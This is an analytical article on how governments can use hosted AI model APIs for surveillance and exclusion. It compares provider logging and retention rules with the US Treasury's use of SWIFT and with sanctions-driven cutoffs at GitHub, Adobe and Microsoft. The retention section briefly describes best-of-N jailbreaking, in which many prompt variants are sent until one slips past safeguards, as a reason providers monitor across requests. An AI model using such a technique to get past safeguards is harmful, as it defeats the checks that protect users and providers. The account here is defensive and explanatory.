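# Centralized AI model APIs as instruments of state surveillance and coercion

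## Hosted models and the two kinds of leverage they give a government

A hosted model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that people use over the internet and that runs on servers belonging to its developer or a cloud company. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known examples. Most people type into an app or a web page. Businesses more often connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests to the model and receive answers. In both cases, the company that runs the service (the provider) controls the accounts, logs and filters.

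A government with authority over a provider can demand records of what users typed, and it can order the provider to stop serving some of them. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, University of Surrey, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls that made this possible also help providers catch people who use models for fraud or hacking, so few people propose removing them altogether.

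### What happens to a request

When a woman in Ohio opens ChatGPT to ask about a symptom, OpenAI knows a fair amount about her before she types anything. According to its *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects account holders' names, contact details, dates of birth, payment information and transaction histories. Her browser also sends her IP address (the number that identifies her internet connection), the time of her visit and details of her device, and OpenAI infers her general location from the IP address. A free account under an invented name is weaker evidence of identity than a paid one, but the IP address still identifies an internet company that may know who the subscriber is.

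A user's question is encrypted in transit to protect it from eavesdroppers. The provider or its contractor decrypts it on arrival, because the model ordinarily needs readable text. For business customers who choose processing in the United States or Europe, OpenAI has the network company Cloudflare decrypt requests inside that region. Classifiers, separate programs that score text for signs of prohibited use, then check the request. The provider can refuse a request because of its content, or refuse all requests from an account or a country. Otherwise, the model generates an answer on the provider's chips, and the provider sends it back.

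By default, OpenAI logs API prompts, responses and classifier results for abuse monitoring. In the app, the conversation also remains in the user's history until she deletes it. Staff may review flagged content, and OpenAI can warn a user, limit her access or end it. Its privacy policy also allows it to give personal data to government authorities, on grounds that include a legal demand and the company's determination, "in our sole discretion", that someone has violated its terms.

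Requests through the API are harder to trace to an individual. When a hospital builds a symptom checker on a hosted model, the hospital holds the account. Unless it sends patients' names with their questions, an investigator needs the hospital's own records to find out who typed a given question. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names the cloud company as the data processor (the firm that handles data on the customer's behalf) on Amazon's and Google's platforms. A government that wants logs from Amazon's platform may therefore have to approach Amazon instead of Anthropic. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, does its own abuse monitoring and can suspend a customer.

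Choosing where data is stored has only a limited effect. OpenAI's data-residency option keeps prompts and outputs in a chosen region, but it doesn't cover account details, billing information or usage statistics, the records that tie content to a name.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. When users run one on their own machines, their prompts stay there, and no provider can close their accounts. Police who want a record must find and search the machine. This privacy also protects criminals. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, users can train the safeguards out of a model once its weights are public, and no provider monitors what they do next. The most capable open-weight models also need expensive hardware and are less capable than the best hosted ones.

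### How long the record lasts

How long a provider keeps prompts, outputs and account records limits what a later order can reach. Anthropic lists its retention periods for consumers in *How long do you store my data?* and for businesses in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* These periods are similar to OpenAI's, except for content that breaks the rules.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
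| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The same, but up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training |
| API traffic by default | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Content that breaks usage rules | No stated limit | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years |

Both companies keep data longer when the law requires it. Some API features also need longer storage to work, so an uploaded file can stay until the customer deletes it.

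Some business customers negotiate a zero-retention contract in place of the provider's default data retention, so the provider keeps neither their prompts nor the responses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI approves these customers individually and has never offered the option on consumer ChatGPT plans. "Zero" is a slight overstatement, because OpenAI still keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. Anthropic still keeps classifier results and anything the law requires it to store, and may hold a flagged session for up to two years.

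From 9 June 2026, Anthropic put these contracts under strain by requiring 30 days' retention for its strongest models on every platform. It explained in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, means sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards, and a filter that examines one request at a time can miss the series. Anthropic said that only a small group of approved reviewers could open retained conversations, through a controlled path, and that each access was logged in a record they could not alter.

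Many customers in regulated industries had difficulty with Anthropic's rule. On 19 August, OpenAI offered them an alternative in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its automated systems would look for patterns across requests while the content stayed on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that only the customer held. OpenAI's staff would see the category and severity of an alert but none of the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's rule. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a similar design, in which monitoring data can be stored in the customer's cloud account and flags go to the customer's own reviewers. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models, Anthropic's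 most capable generally available line, with zero retention. Anthropic may withdraw this arrangement, and OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer.

Zero-retention contracts limit surveillance far more than they limit exclusion. A provider cannot hand over a prompt it did not keep, so a government has to go to the customer for it. But the provider can still close the account. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic under zero retention.

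### Farrell and Newman's argument

The standard account of how companies in the middle of a network give governments power comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), they argued against a common view that the cross-border ties of globalization disperse power and leave countries dependent on one another.

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. Farrell and Newman start from the premise that a few nodes tend to collect most of the ties. Newcomers are more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties. A messaging service becomes more useful to each member as others join, and one central exchange costs less to run than many separate links. Central nodes also have access to more information, which attracts further members. These hubs are hard to displace because a challenger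 must offer a better service and also persuade many users to switch at about the same time. Businesses build hubs for profit or efficiency, and governments later discover that they can use them for statecraft.

Farrell and Newman describe two kinds of leverage that a state can gain from a network hub. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else, is the state's power to gather information from traffic passing through the hub. The chokepoint effect is its power to deny others access to the hub or penalize them for using it. Both predate the internet. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly over the communications infrastructure of international trade and made extensive plans to use it to disrupt its enemies' economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication.

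A state in a central position can use these powers only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions, meaning laws and agencies, that can act through it. Farrell and Newman's two cases differ on the second condition. The United States and its allies could use SWIFT, the bank-messaging cooperative near Brussels, for both surveillance and exclusion, as long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States gathered information on a vast scale from companies on its own soil. "This is a home game for us," said Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency. But Farrell and Newman judged that the United States had no institutions that could oblige those companies to cut other states off. In Europe, privacy laws limited what commercial internet providers could collect or store, which made it harder for European governments to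 conduct surveillance through them.

But institutions can change. Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who regarded the June 2026 order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running AI model. Before then, foreign use of American software over the internet had not generally counted as an export.

Farrell and Newman also set limits to the theory. Oil markets have enough suppliers that no single point controls them. Coercion also gives its targets a reason to leave. After Washington cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE off from its suppliers, for example, Beijing reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner warns that commentators now apply the word "weaponized" to almost anything. He argues that the leverage is strongest where each user benefits from the others' presence and where a rival would need massive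 fixed investment, and that it is fragile where a new technology could displace the hub.

### Where hosted AI fits, and where it does not

The United States and China can easily claim jurisdiction over the leading AI developers. Together they control roughly nine-tenths of the computing power behind frontier AI, and their developers built all fifty of the highest-ranked foundation models (large general-purpose models). Woodward and Rogoyski take both figures from an April 2026 index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects tracked in the index had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American.

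Those figures are for countries, and they combine the United States and China, which are rivals. A French company that loses access to American models can turn to Chinese ones, though using a Chinese hosted service would put it within reach of another government. Farrell's *The Weaponized World Economy* describes this shift, in which powers other than the United States have chokepoints of their own. A model's country of origin also doesn't determine who can switch it off. Once the French company has downloaded Chinese weights and runs them on its own hardware, the Chinese government cannot disable that copy remotely.

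The theory is less good at explaining why users stay. Woodward and Rogoyski think it fits frontier AI, but add that the hub is "not a network but a handful of products" and the cloud infrastructure behind them. That qualification matters more than they allow. A bank that leaves SWIFT loses its channel to the banks that stay, whereas a law firm that moves from Claude to Google's Gemini still gets its answers, whoever else uses either product. The firm's reasons to stay are the quality of the model and the work of rebuilding its software around another one. Those are real obstacles, but the firm can deal with them without waiting for anyone else to move.

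Trends in training costs both strengthen and weaken a government's leverage. The hardware and energy bill for a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, which keeps most competitors out and, on Drezner's reasoning, should make the leverage durable. But better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that developers could reproduce in 2026, for single-digit millions of dollars, a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023. A government can therefore withhold the newest capability for a time, but will find it much harder to withhold last year's. It keeps leverage over users who need the best model, as a team defending a power grid against AI-assisted attackers might.

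Surveillance depends less than exclusion does on market concentration and a lack of substitutes. A substitute helps a user who has lost access, but it does not erase the prompts already logged. Even a provider with a small market share holds full records on its own customers, so a state needs much less concentration to read users' prompts than to cut users off. Prompts also reveal more than payment messages, the theory's original case. A payment message identifies the parties and the sum, while a prompt may contain the whole contract and the user's doubts about it.

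### Five questions for each case

Orders to providers range from a warrant for one person's chats to the withdrawal of a model worldwide. Five questions help to compare them.

1. **Who had jurisdiction?** The provider, the cloud company and the data centre may answer to different governments.
2. **What legal instrument did the government use?** A judge's warrant, a sanctions list and a letter from a ministry differ in who must approve them and in who finds out.
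3. **What could the provider technically do?** Deleted logs are beyond its power to disclose, and a provider that does not know its users' nationality cannot exclude only foreigners.
4. **What substitutes existed?** The time and cost of switching count here, as well as the quality of the alternative.
5. **What redress did the affected people have?** Farrell and Newman wrote about power between states, and their theory has little to offer on this point. For the person whose chats the police read, or the business that lost its model in the middle of a job, it matters whether anyone had to tell them, and whether a court or the provider would hear an appeal.

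## SWIFT: bank messages used to watch payments and to exclude countries

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries payment instructions between banks. It is a Belgian cooperative owned by its member institutions, and it holds no deposits and moves no money. When a German importer pays a Korean supplier, the importer's bank debits the importer's account and sends a SWIFT message asking another bank to pass on the payment. If the German and Korean banks hold no accounts with each other, the instruction goes through a correspondent bank that has accounts for both. Each bank then adjusts the balances on its own books. SWIFT authenticates the sender, delivers the message in a standard format and keeps a record of it.

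Banks used to send these instructions by public telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. In the 1970s, First National City Bank of New York (later Citibank) developed a faster system called MARTI and hoped to sell it to other banks. As Farrell and Newman recount, European banks and the company's American competitors feared becoming dependent on MARTI, so they built a shared system, SWIFT. It opened in 1973 and sent its first message in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

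European competition law extended SWIFT's reach. SWIFT had refused to admit La Poste, the French postal company, saying it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, ruled that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to open its network. More institutions then joined and came to depend on it.

A bank that loses access to SWIFT can still send instructions by telex, fax or another messaging service if its partners accept them and check them by hand. An asset freeze is much stricter because it forbids other banks from dealing with the target at all.

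### The Treasury's access to the messages

Shortly after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT to hand over messages for what became the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. It used administrative subpoenas, which need no judge's approval. According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), SWIFT at the time kept identical copies of all relevant messages on servers in Europe and the United States. An order served in the United States therefore covered payments between two Europeans.

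*The New York Times* and other American newspapers exposed the programme in June 2006. That September, Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken data protection law. But the Treasury's access changed only when SWIFT split its servers into an American zone and a European one on 1 January 2010. The Treasury then needed Europe's consent to keep receiving the European messages.

In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected a first agreement with the United States by 378 votes to 196. Agence Europe's *Commission welcomes transatlantic cooperation in terrorist finance tracking* recounts that Parliament accepted a revised version in July, after requiring that Europol, the EU's police agency, be able to block data transfers.

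Under the agreement, the Treasury sends a request about once a month, specifying message types and regions. Europol checks that the request is as narrow as possible, and SWIFT then delivers the messages in bulk. The Treasury keeps them in a database with no connection to any other. Before each search, an analyst must enter information linking it to terrorism. Three full-time overseers appointed by SWIFT and one appointed by the European Commission can watch searches as they happen and block them. The Treasury must delete messages that no analyst has opened within five years.

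The European Commission reviewed how this worked over the three years to November 2021. Analysts ran 29,807 searches. The overseers checked all of them, queried 697 and blocked 114 (fewer than one in 250) for being too broad. The review team also examined 20 searches it had chosen itself and found no breach. The low rate of blocking could mean that the analysts were careful or that the overseers were lenient, and it is impossible to tell which from the published figures.

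Europol's check looks weaker. It took two days on average, and Europol did not need to ask for more information on any of the 33 requests. Europol also has little reason to refuse a request, because it benefits from the data. It received almost half of the programme's leads and initiated 52 requests for searches itself.

The review found two problems with deletion. In September 2020, the Treasury discovered that it had accidentally kept raw data past the five-year limit while moving its storage. It deleted the data within a week, and analysts had never been able to search it. The second problem, still unresolved when the review ended, was that any message an analyst opens, even for a few seconds, counts as "extracted data" and is no longer subject to the five-year limit. Analysts close most of these messages without using them, but the review team received no assurance that the Treasury ever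 deleted them. The Treasury said it was working on a software change to return unused messages to the five-year schedule.

Outsiders cannot easily judge the scale of the programme, because the Treasury keeps the number of messages it receives secret. It argues that detailed figures would show terrorists which regions and message types to avoid. Individuals can ask their national data protection authority whether the Treasury has respected their rights, but they have no right to learn whether it holds their data, and people who don't know that it does have little reason to complain. By the time of the review, the Treasury had received no such inquiry from a European authority, and nobody had brought a claim for redress in the United States.

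European governments have nonetheless come to value the programme. It produced about 58,700 leads for them and Europol in the three years under review. Agence Europe reports 70,991 leads for 2016 to 2018, some of which contributed to investigations of attacks in Stockholm, Barcelona and Turku. A lead is only a possible clue, and the Treasury said it often received no feedback on whether its leads had been useful. In its 2026 counter-terrorism agenda, the European Commission proposed an EU financial data retrieval system.

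### How Washington moved a Belgian cooperative

The United States could order SWIFT to produce records from its American servers, but it had no direct authority to make the Belgian cooperative expel a member. It secured the exclusions it wanted through EU law in 2012 and 2022, and through threats alone in 2018.

In February 2012, the US Senate's banking committee approved a bill that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT and its directors if it continued to serve blacklisted Iranian banks. The following month, the EU prohibited companies from providing financial messaging services to the Iranian banks on its own sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected about 30 of them on 17 March. European governments also wanted to restrain Iran's nuclear programme, so the American threat may have hastened a decision they would have taken anyway. SWIFT reconnected most of the banks in early 2016, after Iran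 accepted limits on its nuclear work.

The second exclusion of Iran went against European policy. In May 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement and restored American sanctions, including penalties on foreign companies. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". In August, the EU updated a law that forbids European companies to comply with those sanctions. But on 2 November, the US Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, warned that SWIFT could face sanctions if it served the listed Iranian banks. Three days later, SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks. It called the step regrettable and said it was acting to protect the stability of the global financial system.

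SWIFT's directors come from large banks, and those banks need accounts in New York to make payments in dollars. Losing those accounts would have cost them far more than any European fine for obeying Washington. Farrell and Newman argued that the United States could use SWIFT for coercion only if its allies agreed, but in November 2018 the American threat was enough to make SWIFT comply without that agreement.

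After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the allies acted together, and the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks starting on 12 March. It initially spared Gazprombank and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, because European customers used them to pay for energy. Sberbank lost access in June. The EU could target individual banks because every institution on SWIFT has its own identifying code.

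### Effects on trade and policy

After each exclusion, some of the expected economic damage appeared, but other sanctions arrived at nearly the same time.

| | Iran, 2012 | Iran, 2018 | Russia, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other measures | EU oil embargo; US penalties on foreign banks dealing with Iran's central bank | Renewed US sanctions on oil and banking | Freeze on central bank reserves; bank asset freezes; export controls |
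| Trade | Oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013 | Oil exports fell by more than three-quarters by late 2019 | Record current-account surplus in 2022 |
| Target's policy | Accepted nuclear limits in 2015 | Enriched uranium to 60 per cent by 2021 | Continued the war |

The timing makes it hard to isolate the effect of disconnecting banks from SWIFT. When the EU disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, it had already frozen their assets, so European banks could hardly have dealt with them anyway. In Russia, the rouble plunged and the central bank raised its interest rate from 9.5 to 20 per cent on 28 February 2022, almost two weeks before the seven banks lost access. The freeze on the central bank's reserves is an obvious cause, but Western leaders had also announced the SWIFT measure on 26 February, so traders were reacting to both.

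Researchers also cannot simply compare the banks that lost access with those that kept it. Governments cut off banks partly for their ties to the Russian state and spared others for their role in energy payments, so the two groups would have fared differently even if none had lost access.

Most studies therefore measure sanctions as a whole. Laudati and Pesaran (2023), in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy Using Newspaper Coverage*, built an index of the intensity of sanctions on Iran over three decades. They estimated that without sanctions the economy would have grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year on average, instead of 3 per cent. Haidar (2017), in *Sanctions and Export Deflection*, tracked individual Iranian non-oil exporters. After sanctions in 2008, about two-thirds of these exports shifted to countries that had not imposed sanctions, though exporters had to cut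 their prices. This happened before Iran lost access to SWIFT, but it shows how a fall in trade with sanctioning countries can overstate the target's loss.

Predictions of the damage to Russia's economy were much too pessimistic. Alexei Kudrin, a former finance minister, estimated in 2014 that losing SWIFT could reduce Russia's output by 5 per cent. In April 2022, the International Monetary Fund forecast that the war and all the sanctions together would reduce it by 8.5 per cent that year. Output fell by between 1 and 2 per cent. High energy prices and the banks that remained connected to SWIFT limited the decline, so it is weak evidence of what a complete exclusion would do.

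Evidence on whether sanctions change a government's policy is more disputed. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues (2007) judged that about a third of the sanctions they studied had at least partly succeeded. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Pape had reviewed 40 cases that an earlier edition counted as successes and accepted only five. He attributed many of the others to military force, or found that the target had never conceded.

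The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is the best case for SWIFT exclusion. Exclusion probably helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but the terms on offer seem to have mattered at least as much. Iranians had elected a president who favoured negotiation, and the United States had accepted some uranium enrichment on Iranian soil. After abandoning the agreement in 2018, the United States applied similar economic pressure but made much broader demands, and Iran expanded its nuclear programme.

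### Whether repeated use drives others away

In March 2016, the US Treasury secretary, Jack Lew, warned that overusing financial sanctions could push business out of the American financial system. Russia's actions give this some support. Its central bank responded to the 2014 sanctions by creating its own messaging service, SPFS. *Exorbitant Privilege and Economic Sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik, Peeva and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of Russian imports invoiced in yuan rose from 3 per cent to 20 per cent within a year of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

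But SPFS has stopped growing. It had 573 participants in mid-2026, down from 584 at the end of 2024, according to Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026). The central bank attributed an 11 per cent fall in traffic in 2025 to several large banks temporarily using another of its systems. Western governments have also made SPFS risky to join. In June 2024 the EU barred its banks outside Russia from using it, and that November the US Treasury warned that it might treat a foreign bank's decision to join as a red flag. In October 2026 Russia was still urging African countries to adopt SPFS, according to Interfax's *РФ призвала Африку переходить к альтернативным механизмам передачи фининформации* (2026).

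Russian companies have other routes too. The head of Promsvyazbank, one of the seven banks disconnected in March 2022, says about 15,000 companies use A7, a Russian payment network with its own digital token. In Sputnik's *揺らぐグローバル決済システム その陰で、代替システムは独自の市場へと変化* (2026), a Russian state media report, he says A7 handles up to 2,000 payments a day. Even if his figures are right, that is a tiny number for a country's foreign trade.

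China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) is a more serious alternative. It opened in 2015 and, unlike SWIFT, also settles payments, in yuan. 金融界's *零售支付收缩、跨境结算走强，支付体系风向变了？* (2026), an article on Chinese central bank data, puts its turnover at 61.34 trillion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, up 35 per cent from a year earlier. At the end of August, CIPS had 1,853 participants, 211 of them direct, and nearly 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions used it, according to 经济日报's *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景* (2026).

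CIPS still handles few transactions compared with SWIFT. It processed about 27,000 payments a day in that quarter, while SWIFT was already carrying about 18 million messages a day in 2016. One payment can generate several messages, and SWIFT also carries messages about securities, but this explains only part of the gap. Many banks also send their instructions to CIPS through SWIFT.

SWIFT's statistics miss some of the shift, however. China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, said in October 2026 that the yuan accounted for 3 to 4 per cent of international payments by SWIFT's count. Caixin's *潘功胜：人民币在国际支付中占比在6%-7% 排全球第三* (2026) reports that he put the share at 6 to 7 per cent once CIPS and transfers inside banks were included. Sanctions are only one cause of the yuan's growing use. China is also a major trading partner for many countries, and its government has promoted the yuan abroad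 since 2009.

America's allies also had a reason to leave, but they barely tried. In 2019, France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a company for trading with Iran without dollar payments. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023. Banks feared American penalties whichever channel they used.

The overuse argument is therefore right about the targeted countries, but much less so about others. Most banks outside Russia and Iran have at most added a second channel, and they can join CIPS without giving up SWIFT. This still weakens Washington's leverage, because a bank that already has a second channel has less to fear from losing SWIFT.

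### What carries over to AI models

The Treasury's programme shows that a government can turn a company's routine records into a long-term archive. The Treasury collects new messages about once a month and can keep them for five years. AI providers normally delete API prompts much sooner, so a government that wanted a similar archive of prompts would need a standing order for regular copies. The programme's controls could also apply to that archive, requiring analysts to justify each search and allowing independent overseers to stop it. Such rules can fail, as they did when messages viewed for a few seconds lost their deletion date.

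Europe would find it harder to bargain over AI APIs than it did over SWIFT. SWIFT is a European cooperative, and once it moved European messages off American servers, the European Parliament could demand safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so the US government retains authority over them even when they store a customer's prompts in Europe. For the same reason, it does not need an EU regulation or a threat against foreign directors to make them exclude someone.

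SWIFT exclusion is more precise, though. SWIFT knows which bank is behind each code, so it could disconnect seven Russian banks while leaving the rest of the country connected. Anthropic had no equally quick way to single out foreigners when the June 2026 order came.

If governments repeatedly use AI APIs for surveillance or coercion, customers are also likely to leave faster than banks have left SWIFT. A bank has to persuade its partners to switch too, and they may fear sanctions themselves, whereas a software company can connect a second model on its own, even before any government threatens its access to the first.

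## Sanctions that switched off hosted software: GitHub, Adobe and Microsoft

The sanctions laws that bind SWIFT's member banks also bind companies that sell online software. Banks have departments to deal with sanctions, but many software customers have never read a sanctions order. Between 2019 and 2025, programmers in Iran, designers in Venezuela, a prosecutor in The Hague and an oil refiner in India lost or nearly lost accounts.

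### How sanctions reach an online account

American sanctions mainly target either named people and companies or whole territories, such as Iran or Crimea. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of the people and companies it has blocked. Americans must freeze their property and may not provide them with services. Sanctions on a territory forbid Americans to supply most goods and services to anyone there. The EU also freezes the assets of people and companies it lists, and forbids European businesses to give them money or "economic resources". Since December 2023 it has separately banned the supply of business management software to companies established in Russia.

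Hosting makes sanctions much more powerful because a company that hosts software supplies a service every time the customer logs in. New sanctions can therefore end a subscription that was legal when the customer paid for it, and the company only has to close the account. When Adobe sold Photoshop on a disc, the export was over once the customer had the disc, and later sanctions could not stop the program from working.

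Governments allow exceptions to sanctions by issuing licences. A general licence covers anyone who meets its terms, while a specific licence goes to one applicant. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024) traces the history of the general licence that lets Americans provide internet services to Iranians. The licence began in 2010 with free services for personal communication, such as email and chat. OFAC extended it to paid services in 2013 and added cloud services, collaboration platforms and automated translation in 2022.

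Companies must draw fine distinctions under the licence. OFAC's guidance (2024) allows office software but not enterprise management software, such as payroll software. An American cloud company may host a foreign customer's news site for Iranians without checking why each visitor uses it. But if the customer offers payroll software in Iran, the cloud company has to work out whether its support is a banned export.

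OFAC can fine a company even if it did not know its customer was under sanctions. The maximum fine for each violation is several hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Few companies earn enough from Iranian customers to justify that risk, or even the cost of legal advice, so many cut off more people than the law requires, a practice known as over-compliance.

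In December 2018, the workplace chat service Slack closed accounts in Iran, Cuba, Syria and other sanctioned places. Investigating & Archiving the Scholarly Git Experience's *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community* notes that users got no warning and could not appeal. Slack later apologised for closing some accounts by mistake. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) says that Iranians who cannot get foreign services fall back on domestic ones, which their own government can monitor and censor.

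Exemptions have recently become harder to get. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) suspended several general licences in August 2026, including those for conferences and some educational activities. MLex's *US tightens Iran sanctions licensing policy, fine for violations* (2026) reports that in September OFAC also adopted a presumption that it would refuse specific licences for Iran.

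### GitHub's limits on Iran, Syria and Crimea

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, stores software projects in online folders called repositories. In July 2019 it restricted accounts in Iran, Syria, Crimea and other places under American sanctions. GeekWire's *Microsoft-owned GitHub restricts accounts* (2019) reports that its chief executive, Nat Friedman, wrote that it was "painful" to hear how the restrictions had hurt people. He added that GitHub did no more than the law required.

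GitHub kept public repositories, which anyone can read, open but cut off access to private repositories and paid features. GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) offered users only one way to regain access to their private work, by making it public. GitHub warned that they could not undo this, and it believed the law barred it from letting them download or delete the contents instead. Programmers usually keep a copy of their code on their own computers, so for many the main loss would have been the discussions and shared workspace around a project.

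GitHub uses IP addresses and payment history to infer users' locations, and does not consider nationality or ethnicity. A trip to a sanctioned region can therefore affect an account. Users can appeal, but an appeal only helps if GitHub got their location wrong. Silicon Republic's *GitHub has blocked developers from Iran, Syria and Crimea* (2019) describes a developer in Crimea who had to prove that he did not live there.

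GitLab, GitHub's main rival, was little help to blocked developers because it had moved its hosted service to Google's cloud in 2018, and Google blocked many of the same places. Developers could still install GitLab's free version on their own servers.

On 5 January 2021, GitHub announced a specific licence from OFAC that covered all its services in Iran, free and paid (*Advancing developer freedom*, 2021). The company had spent more than two years obtaining the licence.

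*The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) followed 5,743 Iranian developers and found that about a third stopped contributing during the restrictions. About 96 per cent of those returned after the licence. That figure is weaker evidence of recovery than it looks, because the sample excluded anyone with no activity in 2022 and so would have missed most developers who left for good. The researchers also could not tell who had stopped because of the sanctions. Public repositories were open to Iranian developers throughout, so those who carried on did not necessarily find a way around the restrictions, although the study suggests they did.

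Syrian developers waited longer. GitHub restored their private and paid features in 2025, after the United States eased its sanctions on Syria, and gave them access to Copilot, its AI assistant for writing code. Its rules now differ considerably by place:

| | Code hosting | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | All services, under licence | Needs separate US authorization |
| Syria | All services | Available |
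| Cuba | Generally available | Needs US authorization |
| Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | Mainly public repositories, for non-commercial use | Needs US authorization |
| North Korea | None | Needs US authorization |

Copilot depends on hosted models, so ordinary sanctions and export rules already blocked some countries from using hosted AI before the June 2026 order to Anthropic.

### Adobe's notice to Venezuela

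In early October 2019, Adobe told its Venezuelan customers that it would deactivate their accounts on 28 October. It cited Executive Order 13884, which President Trump had signed on 5 August. Customers had until the deadline to download their files, and Adobe said the order prevented it from giving refunds.

The order froze the property of Venezuela's government but did not ban trade with ordinary Venezuelans, and The Next Web (2019) wrote that it was "hard to see why such drastic action was required". One possible explanation is that the order's definition of the government included state companies and anyone acting for them, and Adobe may have had no reliable way to identify them among its individual subscribers.

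Within days, Adobe agreed to pay refunds and to keep Behance, its site for displaying artists' work, open in Venezuela (Thacker, 2019, *Adobe to refund Venezuelan users affected by US sanctions*). By 29 October, it had received a US licence to provide all its digital media products there (Engadget, 2019). Adobe promised to restore any lost access within a week and gave affected subscribers 90 days free.

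Adobe may not have needed the licence, since a company can apply for one just to be certain. Adobe's customers had few good alternatives while they waited. The company had moved to subscriptions in 2013 and by 2019 no longer sold permanent copies of its programs.

### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the war crimes court in The Hague, three months after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May, the Associated Press article *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (2025) reported that Khan had lost access to his email and bank accounts. Court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled his email address, forcing him to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Some non-governmental organisations also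 stopped working with the court, and the leaders of one would not answer its emails.

Microsoft disputed the story. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company's measures had in no way involved ending services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft said the court itself moved Khan's email to Proton, according to a Belgian outlet cited in Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*.

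Both accounts could be largely true. The sanctions then covered Khan but not the court, so Microsoft could lawfully serve the court but had reason to fear serving Khan. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection". This does not establish whether Microsoft closed the account or the court did so to protect its other services. Either way, Khan lost his work email because of the sanctions.

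In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. In September 2026 it decided to stop using all systems owned by companies under American jurisdiction, according to *Больше никакой Америки* (2026), a report in the Russian trade publication CNews.

The court could lose European suppliers too. The same month, ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court as companies worried about American sanctions. CNews reported that other firms were also anxious. A Dutch company without American owners can still depend on American software, or on banks that need access to dollars.

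Anderson's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) reported that on 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions to the whole court and gave it and its supporters a six-month ultimatum. The effect on the court's software is unclear. Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Russian state media report, relayed a Dutch newspaper's finding that on 9 October the Treasury had also issued a licence with no end date, allowing American IT companies to keep supplying the court with enterprise software. But in mid-November, Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026) reported that the sanctions were significantly hampering the court's daily work, partly by obstructing its use of Microsoft's services.

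A licence permits a company to supply the court but does not require it to, so over-compliance could explain the difference. Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) reports that Microsoft had already left in September. This claim deserves little weight because it comes from the Russian state agency TASS, which cited a single defence lawyer.

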